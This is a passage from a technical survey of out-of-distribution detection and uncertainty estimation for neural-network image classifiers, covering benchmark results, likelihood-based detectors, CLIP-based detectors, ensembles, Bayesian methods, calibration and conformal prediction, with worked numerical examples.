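| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.803 | 0.917 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.825 | 0.909 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.619 | 0.747 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
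| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.787 | 0.913 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.819 | 0.923 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.848 | 0.890 | – | – |

No method is best on every benchmark. ASH ranks first on ImageNet-1K but last on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours do well on CIFAR-10 but fall behind plain softmax on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. ODIN now scores below plain softmax in both CIFAR-10 columns. On all three benchmarks, the energy score beats softmax on far-OOD images but is slightly worse on near-OOD images. In practice, the information that softmax discards helps mainly with inputs that are easy to detect.

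Outlier exposure does best on near-OOD pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, but it does worse than softmax on far-OOD pictures for ImageNet-200. It also leads on near-OOD pictures for CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Zhang and colleagues attribute that lead to outliers that resemble one of the test sets. They did not run outlier exposure on ImageNet-1K because outliers that do not overlap with the test pictures are hard to find.

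The choice of network can also change how the detectors rank. ReAct and ASH, the two best methods for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, did much worse on vision transformers, a newer kind of network, while relative Mahalanobis improved. Training on mixtures of distorted versions of each picture also helped, raising ASH's score on near-OOD pictures from 0.782 to 0.822, the best result in the comparison.

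Most detectors lost more than 0.10 in AUROC on near-OOD images when blurred, restyled or resampled images of known classes also counted as in-distribution, because the detectors flagged many of these known-class images as OOD.

*RankOOD* (2025) presents a newer method that changes training, but it was not consistently the best. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, it ranked among the top four methods on four of six OOD datasets and had the second-best average FPR@95 on both near- and far-OOD data.

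### Benchmarks of 2026

OpenOOD mostly tests one training recipe for each network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and training recipe explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. SCALE, a relative of ASH, had the best average rank (5.15). GRAM, which looks for unusual correlations between features at several layers, averaged 6.54 and varied less from one network to another.

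Training recipes that raised the classifier's accuracy above the standard 76% tended to make detection slightly worse. Some blend pairs of training pictures, which narrows the range of the largest logits, so those of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. ReAct and SCALE depend on activation patterns typical of standard training and performed worse when those patterns changed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* therefore recommends detectors based on distances or feature statistics for networks trained in unusual ways.

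The same experiments help to separate unusual inputs from wrong answers. The researchers split the familiar pictures by whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and compared each group with the OOD pictures:

| Detector | OOD against correct answers | OOD against wrong answers | Correct against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
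| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

GRAM detected unfamiliar images equally well in both comparisons, but it detected the classifier's mistakes no better than chance. Softmax detected mistakes well but often failed to distinguish them from unfamiliar images.

The rankings change again when the tests go beyond natural photographs. In their study of multi-layer detectors, Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 existing methods on natural photographs, medical images and industrial inspection images. Averaged over the three domains, energy had an AUROC of 0.641, softmax 0.708, ReAct 0.746, nearest neighbours 0.847, Mahalanobis 0.865 and ViM 0.869. Mahalanobis++ had the highest AUROC, 0.891, among the existing methods that needed no outside examples of OOD data. On a classifier of wheat images, energy had an AUROC of only 0.261, which means it usually scored OOD images as more familiar than wheat images.

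On ImageNet, changing the weights and test pictures was enough to move the original Mahalanobis detector from among the worst in the OpenOOD table to close to the top in a newer comparison. It scored 0.554 on near-OOD and 0.743 on far-OOD pictures in OpenOOD, and 0.898 in the newer comparison, where Energy fell to 0.417. The scores are not directly comparable, because the newer comparison added pictures of digits and clothes to the tests and used a ResNet-50 from a newer training recipe. *One Model, Many Behaviors* associates that recipe, among others, with a narrower range of logits.

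The study also introduced PRISM, which joins features from several layers, then measures a Mahalanobis distance and a residual. PRISM had the best average score, 0.939, but it scored lower than GRAM on industrial images and lower than relative Mahalanobis on one difficult set of near-OOD photographs (0.688 versus 0.755).

Scores also depend on how closely the unfamiliar pictures resemble the known classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 mislabelled pictures from ImageNet's validation set. Each shows something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a small fish called the Denison barb that was labelled as an electric ray. Since these pictures come from the same set as the pictures of known classes, a detector cannot rely on differences in how they were collected.

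Across eight classifiers and 21 detectors, the lowest FPR@95 on these pictures was 64.4%, so even the best combination accepted almost two-thirds of them. Variants of the Mahalanobis detector performed best for six of the eight classifiers. For one of the strongest classifiers, seven different detectors were each the best on at least one of 15 test sets. With that classifier, the best detector's FPR@95 ranged from 1.2% on photographs of plants to 65.0% on the mislabelled pictures.

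Rozumnyi and colleagues got better results from networks that match pictures with text. Detectors built on these networks compare a picture with the names of the known classes and with a list of other names, then compute the share of the total similarity that falls on the known classes. When a language model filled the list with names closely related to each known class, the best FPR@95 dropped to about 51%. When the list contained the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it dropped to 6%. The network's features could therefore distinguish most of these objects from the known classes, but the detector needed their names in advance.

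## Detectors that model the inputs

A detector does not need a trained classifier. Engineers can train a network on ordinary, unlabelled inputs and measure how well a new input fits what the network has learned. Most such detectors estimate how probable the input is or test how well a network can reconstruct it. A newer kind uses pretrained networks that match images with text, and needs only the names of the classes.

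### Likelihood

A density model learns a probability density p(x) over inputs. The simplest score is −log p(x), which rises as the density at x falls. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers.

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each number from those before it:

−log p(x) = −Σ_d log p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1})

The score therefore rises with every value that is hard to predict from its predecessors. A normalizing flow, such as Glow, uses an invertible function f to turn the picture into an equally long list z = f(x). Training makes these lists resemble draws from a standard Gaussian N(0, I), and the score is

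−log p(x) = −log N(z; 0, I) − log |det ∂f/∂x|

It rises when z lies far from the origin, or when f stretches the space around x only a little.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles and found that it assigned higher density to SVHN's photographs of house numbers. They divided −log₂ p(x) by the 3,072 pixel values in each picture, so lower scores mean higher density. CIFAR-10 test pictures averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. The gap is about 3,300 bits over a whole picture, so the density was typically about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher for a house number. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, showed the same pattern. Models trained on clothing pictures also assigned higher density to handwritten digits.

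Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because the effect does not occur when the two datasets are swapped. A Glow model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher likelihood than house numbers.

### Why likelihood misleads

The probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density. In many dimensions the two can pull far apart, as a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions shows. Its log density is

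log p(x) = −500 log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

which is greatest at the origin. But ‖x‖² is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that each average 1, so it averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Samples therefore lie near radius √1000 ≈ 31.6, and nearly all fall between 29 and 34. The density at the origin is e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at radius 31.6, or about 10²¹⁷ times. The volume of a thin shell of radius r, however, grows as r⁹⁹⁹, and the product r⁹⁹⁹ exp(−r²/2) peaks at 31.6. A likelihood detector would rate the origin as the most normal point of all, although fewer than one sample in 10⁶⁸ lands within 20 of it.

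Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that image models behave similarly. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow never generated pictures that looked like house numbers. A model trained on pictures of clothing assigned an all-black picture the highest density of any input tested, yet it never generated one.

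Simple pictures are especially prone to this. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain why with a mixture of two Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. The main cloud is a flat disc of width σ and thickness ε. The other is a thin rod of length σ and thickness ε, which receives a tiny share δ of the samples. The density at the centre of the rod exceeds that at the centre of the disc whenever ε < σδ. With σ = 1, δ = one in a million and ε = one in ten million, the rod is ten times denser, though only one sample in a million comes from it. Pictures that vary in fewer ways than the training data can lie on such a rod. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input only if its likelihood is high and the model's density spreads out in enough directions around it.

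Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity due to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For training data from P, unfamiliar data from Q and a model p_θ,

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

The entropy H measures how varied a distribution is, and KL measures how badly the model fits it. A likelihood detector works only if the left side is positive. Suppose the model fits the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian P perfectly, and Q is the same Gaussian with half the standard deviation. Then KL(Q‖p_θ) is 318 and H(Q) − H(P) is −693, so the unfamiliar data from Q have an average log-likelihood 375 higher than data from P.

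Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding faint random noise to the house numbers. The AUROC of a likelihood detector rose from very low values to almost 1. They built a detector that adds more noise to a picture the less it resembles the training pictures, judged by the features of a separate pretrained network. The detector worked about as well when the flow received only the noise. In that version, the pretrained network supplies all the information about the picture's content, and the flow only measures how strong the noise is.

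Background can dominate the likelihood in real data too. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.85 between a picture's likelihood under a model of clothing and its share of black pixels. For bacterial DNA, the likelihood depended heavily on the share of letters that were G or C, and it separated known from unknown kinds of bacteria with an AUROC of only 0.626. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* reports that flows fail because they learn mostly how neighbouring pixels relate and little about what a picture shows.

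Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that a model trained on CIFAR-10 is wrong when it assigns house numbers a high density. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many samples, so the true density there should be zero. This is compatible with the rod and disc, because a model can have its highest density in the wrong place while misplacing only one millionth of its probability, which hardly affects the samples it generates.

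They also prove a limit on every detector that scores single inputs. A score reduces an input to one number, and some other distribution always yields the same spread of scores from different inputs. The detector does no better than chance against that distribution. Anyone who claims that a detector works therefore needs to say which unfamiliar inputs it is meant to catch. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) likewise finds fundamental limitations in generative models as detectors.

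### Likelihood ratios and typicality tests

Ren and colleagues cancel the background with a second model. They train it on copies of the data in which they have replaced a share of the values at random, usually 10–20%. This destroys the objects but keeps the general statistics. If p₀ is the density of the second model, the score, written so that high values are suspicious, is

S(x) = log p₀(x) − log p(x)

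The score rises when the main model assigns an input a likelihood little higher than the background model does. AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.930 for a PixelCNN-type model of CIFAR-10 tested on house numbers, and from 0.626 to 0.755 for the bacteria. The method assumes that both models capture the background equally well. Ren and colleagues chose its settings using other unfamiliar data, such as greyscale versions of CIFAR-10.

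*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) corrects the likelihood for the complexity of the image. The size of the image file after standard compression, such as PNG, provides an estimate of that complexity, so the method doesn't need a second model.

A typicality test rejects inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low:

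S(x) = |−log p(x) − H|

H is the average of −log p over the training data. For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the score is ½ |‖x‖² − 1000|, which is 500 at the origin and zero at radius 31.6. The 2019 typicality paper mostly tested batches, averaging −log p over the pictures in each batch before comparing it with H. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number pictures and all batches of ten, and wrongly flagged 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. With Glow trained on celebrity faces (CelebA), the test could not detect CIFAR-10 pictures at any batch size, because the two sets had almost identical likelihoods. Batches are also of limited use on a robot, because successive camera frames are not independent draws.

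A typicality test can miss strange inputs even when the model is perfect. The point (31.6, 0, 0, …, 0) has exactly the typical likelihood, yet no sample from the Gaussian has a coordinate anywhere near 31.6. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, look for this kind of oddity. They run a modern flow backwards to turn a picture into a list of 3,072 numbers. One test checks whether the numbers follow a bell curve, and another checks for regular patterns among them. The score rises if either test finds something unusual for familiar pictures. They compared it with older methods on the same flows, and these are the AUROCs:

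| Trained on | Tested against | Likelihood | Complexity | Typicality | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

The complexity correction fixes the well-known failure on house numbers, but for models trained on faces it does worse than uncorrected likelihood. The new test does best on every pair in the table, though its score of 0.671 for faces against CIFAR-10 is still weak. The test also raises false alarms on familiar pictures with large plain backgrounds, because the flow fails to turn plain patches into ordinary noise.

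### Reconstruction error and random network distillation

An autoencoder compresses an input into a short code with an encoder e and rebuilds it with a decoder d. The score is the squared error:

S(x) = ‖x − d(e(x))‖²

An autoencoder's reconstruction error rises when the input contains structure that its code cannot represent. Suppose the training points lie on the diagonal between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and a linear autoencoder stores each as a single number, its position along the diagonal. It rebuilds (0.5, −0.5) as (0, 0), an error of 0.5, but it rebuilds (10, 10) perfectly even though that point is far from all the training data. For the same reason, an autoencoder may rebuild a blank picture better than the pictures it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) combines the error with a penalty based on typicality.

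A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. A detector can add noise to an input, let the model clean it, and compare the result with the original:

S(x) = average of ‖x − x̂(x + noise)‖²

where x̂ is the cleaned picture. The score rises when the model fills in the lost detail with something more like its training data. The amount of noise matters, since with very little the model can restore almost anything, and with too much it also changes familiar pictures.

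Other diffusion detectors use the path between picture and noise. DiffPath, for example, measures how fast the path changes and how sharply it bends. Bomatter and colleagues note that its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when the smaller pictures were enlarged to match the larger ones, which blurs them. When the larger pictures were shrunk instead, it fell to 0.502, no better than guessing. Diffusion models can also provide likelihoods, but Kamkari and colleagues found that one trained on clothing gave digits a higher likelihood than clothing.

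Random network distillation (RND) does not try to describe the input at all. Engineers freeze a network r with random weights and train a second network g to imitate its outputs on ordinary inputs. The score is the imitation error:

S(x) = ‖g(x) − r(x)‖²

The score, which is the squared error between the imitator g and the frozen network, rises on inputs unlike those g was trained on. For example, suppose the frozen network computes x² and the imitator is a straight line fitted to inputs very close to 1. The best line is nearly 2x − 1, so the squared error is about (x − 1)⁴, which is 0.0001 at x = 1.1 and 16 at x = 3. The score fails if the imitator generalises too well, because it then matches the frozen network on unfamiliar inputs too. Some robot monitors compute the score at every step because it needs only inputs and a quick comparison.

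### Matching pictures to names

Networks such as CLIP turn pictures and phrases into lists of numbers and learn to make matching pairs point in similar directions. For a picture x and a class name t_c, let s_c be the cosine similarity between their lists. Maximum concept matching (MCM) applies a softmax to these similarities:

MCM(x) = max_c exp(s_c/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

A high MCM(x) means a familiar picture, so 1 − MCM(x) serves as the out-of-distribution score. It rises when no class name matches the picture much better than the others. Like other softmax scores, MCM doesn't measure how strong the matches are overall. With τ = 0.01, the setting that Rozumnyi and colleagues use, similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 give an MCM of 0.993, and so do similarities of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

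NegLabel is the method behind the tests in which Rozumnyi and colleagues added names from outside the task. If N is the set of these negative names,

NegLabel(x) = Σ_c exp(s_c/τ) / [Σ_c exp(s_c/τ) + Σ_{n∈N} exp(s_n/τ)]

The detector treats an input as more suspicious when this fraction is lower. Suppose one negative name has a similarity of 0.20 to each of the two pictures above. The first picture then scores above 0.999 and the second 0.007, so the detector now separates them.

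NegLabel takes its negative names from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and keeps those least similar to the known classes. These names suit pictures of something altogether different but are poorly suited to close relatives of the known classes, such as the mislabelled ImageNet pictures that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected. Averaged over eight networks, the FPR@95 on those pictures was 77.8% for the best detector without negative names and 74.6% for NegLabel with WordNet names. A list written by a language model did better, and adding the WordNet names to it brought no gain on average.

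### When the pretraining data are nearly everything

MCM and NegLabel use the task's list of class names to determine what counts as in-distribution, consistent with Lu and colleagues' definition. This leaves open which inputs are unfamiliar to a network like CLIP, which was trained on a vast collection of web images.

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that unseen categories cannot define what is OOD for such networks, because the networks' categories are open-ended and outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data. They count an object as OOD if it has little to do with the main content of the picture or appears in an unusual form, so an everyday object can qualify.

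Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, define what counts as OOD separately for each network. Their benchmark, OODConceptBench, began with 560 phrases, including fictional objects, culturally specific concepts and unusual viewpoints. A concept is OOD for a network if the similarity between its picture and its name does not exceed that network's threshold. To set the threshold, they took 2,000 background pictures, found each one's highest similarity to any of the phrases, and chose the level that about 95% of these values do not exceed.

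Across 37 networks, the share of pictures above the threshold ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the full set of 30,752 pictures, and from 0.5% to 59.6% on a harder subset. Networks released in 2025 averaged 72.5% on the full set, slightly below the 74.6% average for those released in 2024. Every network did worse on the harder subset, but some drop was to be expected because Luo and colleagues built it from pictures that matched their names poorly according to one version of CLIP.

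A low similarity does not prove that a concept was missing from pretraining, since the network may have trained on many examples of it and still match it weakly. The test also requires the concept's correct name, so engineers can use it to compare networks but not to flag unlabelled pictures during deployment. Because the same picture can be OOD for one network and not for another, this definition is closer to what Sinha and colleagues call functional uncertainty than to a shift in the data.

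## Methods that estimate a network's uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification estimates how far to trust a network's output, whereas out-of-distribution detection looks for unusual inputs. A handwritten digit halfway between a 3 and an 8 may resemble many training examples, yet the network should have low confidence in either label. Conversely, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane with features that distinguish the two animals.

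*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with a weather forecaster. She may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, which reflects aleatoric uncertainty, or she may give 20% as her best estimate but have too little data to be sure of it, and that doubt is epistemic. A single probability does not distinguish the two, so many methods produce several predictions for the same input and compare them.

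### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction p spreads over the classes:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

It is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes have equal shares. Suppose that M networks, the members of an ensemble, predict p₁ to p_M for an input, and that their average is p̄. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + [H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)]

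The left part is the members' average entropy, the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The part in brackets measures epistemic uncertainty. It equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, and it is zero when all members agree. For two members and two classes, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms):

| Predictions of the two members | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
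|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both rows. More training examples might resolve the disagreement in the top row, but they would probably not help with the bottom row, where both members already give each outcome a probability of 0.5.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits the variance instead of the entropy. For one class with predicted probability p, the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) across the members, and the epistemic part is the variance of p across them. For the top row, these are 0.09 and 0.16, so the epistemic share is 64%, compared with 53% under the entropy split.

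### Bayesian networks and the Laplace approximation

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights w instead of a single setting. Bayes' rule combines a prior p(w) with the training data D to give a posterior p(w | D), and the network averages its predictions over that posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Computing the exact posterior over a Bayesian neural network's weights is infeasible for all but the simplest networks. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples that approach the true posterior, but it takes a great deal of computation. With either method, engineers draw several settings of the weights and treat them as ensemble members. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep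 learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reports that Bayesian neural networks have consistently done worse than ensembles in tests. Very different settings of the weights can fit the same data, and the usual variational approximations cover only the region around one of them, so they underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

The Laplace approximation adds a distribution to a network that engineers have already trained. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe the procedure:

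1. Train the network as usual to get weights ŵ.
2. Compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at ŵ.
3. Approximate the posterior by a Gaussian centred on ŵ, with the inverse Hessian as its covariance.
4. Sample weights from this Gaussian, or compute the resulting variance of the output directly.

Suppose that an output is w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ are features, and that the loss has a curvature of 100 along w₁ and 1 along w₂. The weights then have variances of 0.01 and 1. An input with features (1, 0) gets an output variance of 0.01, and one with features (0, 1) gets a variance of 1, because the training data hardly constrained the second weight.

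The full Hessian is far too large to store. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so its Hessian would have some 600 trillion entries. Engineers often apply the method only to the last layer and approximate that layer's Hessian by a product of two smaller matrices. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the two matrices have about 5 million entries in total. The last-layer version ignores uncertainty about the features. If the network computes the same features for an image of an airplane as for an image of a dog, both images get the same variance.

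### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on when the trained network makes predictions. The engineer runs the network T times on the same input and uses the average output as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that defines a distribution over functions. The method needs no retraining if the network already uses dropout, and the T passes can run in parallel.

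They tested it on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the training data, the network's prediction made no sense with or without the extra passes, but the spread across the passes at least showed that the prediction was uncertain.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted models to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points on a curve, with a gap in the middle of the data. Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, as they should, but the dropout variance stayed about the same everywhere. It came closer to the Bayesian pattern when they combined dropout networks trained from different random starts, but this removes the method's computational advantage.

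One reason for this is that, for given weights and a given dropout rate, the variance across passes is the same whether the network was trained on ten examples or a million. For example, if a weight is 2, its feature is 1 and the dropout rate is 10%, with the usual rescaling to keep the average output at 2, the output is 0 in a tenth of the passes and 2.22 in the rest. The variance is 0.44 regardless of how much data led to that weight.

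A deep ensemble consists of M networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights and usually on the data in a different order. M is often 5, so the ensemble needs five times the storage of a single network and five times the compute for training and prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the de facto gold standard. The usual explanation for their performance is that separate training runs reach different solutions.

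An ensemble's uncertainty estimate depends on its members disagreeing where they are wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even if they share an error. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensemble members agreed in this way, even under covariate shift, where errors grew.

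An ensemble's members may disagree for reasons other than a shortage of data. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, analysed ensembles of simplified networks with more adjustable weights than training examples. They proved that the variance among members measures the expected change in a member's prediction if that member were infinitely wide. In experiments with small networks, *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found that estimated epistemic uncertainty did not fall steadily as the training set grew.

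### Estimates from a single pass

Running several networks, or one network several times, can be too slow for a robot that must act many times a second. Single-pass methods estimate uncertainty from one run of one network. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) constrains each layer so that the features roughly preserve distances between inputs. It replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance grows with distance from the training data. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) uses a similar constraint and fits Gaussian distributions to the training features. Low density under these distributions indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the softmax entropy indicates aleatoric uncertainty.

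An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each class. The values αₖ = eₖ + 1 define a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. With two classes, evidence of (0, 0) and evidence of (49, 49) both give an average prediction of (0.5, 0.5), but the epistemic part of the entropy is 0.19 nats in the first case and 0.005 in the second. The basic method can still assign a lot of evidence to inputs far from the training data, and its results are sensitive to the training term that limits the evidence.

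Gillis and Trappenberg rate the methods against two reference points. "Low" means close to or below plain softmax confidence, and "high" means comparable to a deep ensemble. Costs are multiples of those for one ordinary network, with T for the number of sampled passes:

| Method | Training | Each input | OOD detection | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational Bayesian network | 2 | T | medium | medium |
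| Last-layer Laplace | 1, plus the Hessian | about 1 | low | medium |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | T | medium | medium |
| Deep ensemble | M | M | high | high |
| SNGP | 1, plus the constraint | 1 | medium to high | medium to high |
| DDU and relatives | 1, plus the constraint | 1 | high | medium to high |
| Evidential and related networks | 1 | 1 | medium to high | medium |

The ratings combine studies that used different networks and data. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods directly on ImageNet, and its results differ from some of the ratings. DDU was the worst at separating ordinary pictures from mildly distorted ones, with an AUROC of 0.675. The Mahalanobis detector did best, but its training had included distortions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

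Most methods came within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary softmax network at predicting whether the network's answer was right. Evidential networks did considerably better, but they were less accurate to begin with, so they lost that advantage when the researchers let each network decline its most doubtful cases and measured accuracy on the rest. An engineer who only wants to catch likely mistakes on familiar pictures may therefore gain little from a method that needs more computation.

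### Whether the two kinds can be separated

Splitting the entropy always gives two numbers, but they may carry nearly the same information. Mucsányi and colleagues compared the two for the twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions. On ImageNet, the rank correlation was at least 0.78 for every method, where 1 would mean that both numbers rank the pictures identically. Part of this correlation comes from the data, since ambiguous pictures are also rarer in ImageNet and the network learns them less well. The researchers estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. Two unrelated scores, the Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary network's uncertainty, had a correlation of only 0.15.

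*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of the coupling between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is arithmetic. Suppose five ensemble members each put all their probability on one of two classes. They can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives epistemic uncertainties of 0, 0.50 or 0.67 nats. Any value in between requires at least one member to give both classes some probability, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. If four members put all their probability on one class and the fifth gives the other class 1%, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.011 nats and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.003. Most of the total counts as aleatoric, although four of the five members give the second class no probability.

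With N members, this restriction applies when the aleatoric part is below (log 2)/N, or 0.14 nats for five members. Christensen and colleagues proved the exact boundary for two classes and supported it with simulations for more classes. Large networks tend to be confident, so the restriction applies to many of their predictions. In ensembles whose members grew from 4 million to 41 million weights, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, but adding members raised it.

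The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data can reduce, also conflicts with its usual measure, mutual information. Young (2026) proves this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Inputs can be 0 or 1, and all the training data have input 0, where the labels are coin flips. For input 1, the label always equals a hidden bit that has no effect on the training data. The mutual information for input 1 is log 2, its maximum, and more data at input 0 never reduces it, but a single example at input 1 reduces it to zero. Similarly, if a car maker trains a network only on dry roads, more data from dry roads will not teach the network how the car handles on ice. Young also proves that, under one kind of training, the disagreement within an ensemble falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive.

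*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) likewise holds that which uncertainty counts as reducible depends on what the engineers may change, such as the data, the features or the type of model. Researchers also disagree about when epistemic uncertainty is large. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) imagine a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one giving a class a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the models disagree, but close to its minimum if measured by how many models are still plausible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes starting from the decision at hand and its associated loss.

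*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a network to predict its own errors and another to predict persistent ambiguity in the labels. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks. The method needs data that record ambiguity, such as several people's labels for each example, which driving logs and robot demonstrations seldom include.

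### Calibration and temperature scaling

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. If it is right on 80 of the 100 predictions it makes with 90% confidence, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points on those predictions. The expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If the same network makes another 100 predictions with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, its expected calibration error is 5 percentage points.

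Temperature scaling, like ODIN, divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax, but here the engineer chooses the T that gives the correct labels of a held-out set the highest likelihood. With T = 2, the logits (4, 1, 0) give a top probability of 0.74 instead of 0.94. The top class stays the same, so accuracy does not change, and the scaling adds almost no computation.

The method corrects average confidence under the conditions of the held-out set, so the network can again be confidently wrong after the data distribution shifts. Calibration alone also doesn't make a prediction useful. In a town where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who announces a 10% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

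### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's scores into a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. The split version works with any trained classifier:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each one the score sᵢ = 1 − (the probability that the network assigned to the correct label).
3. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
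4. For a new input, output every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

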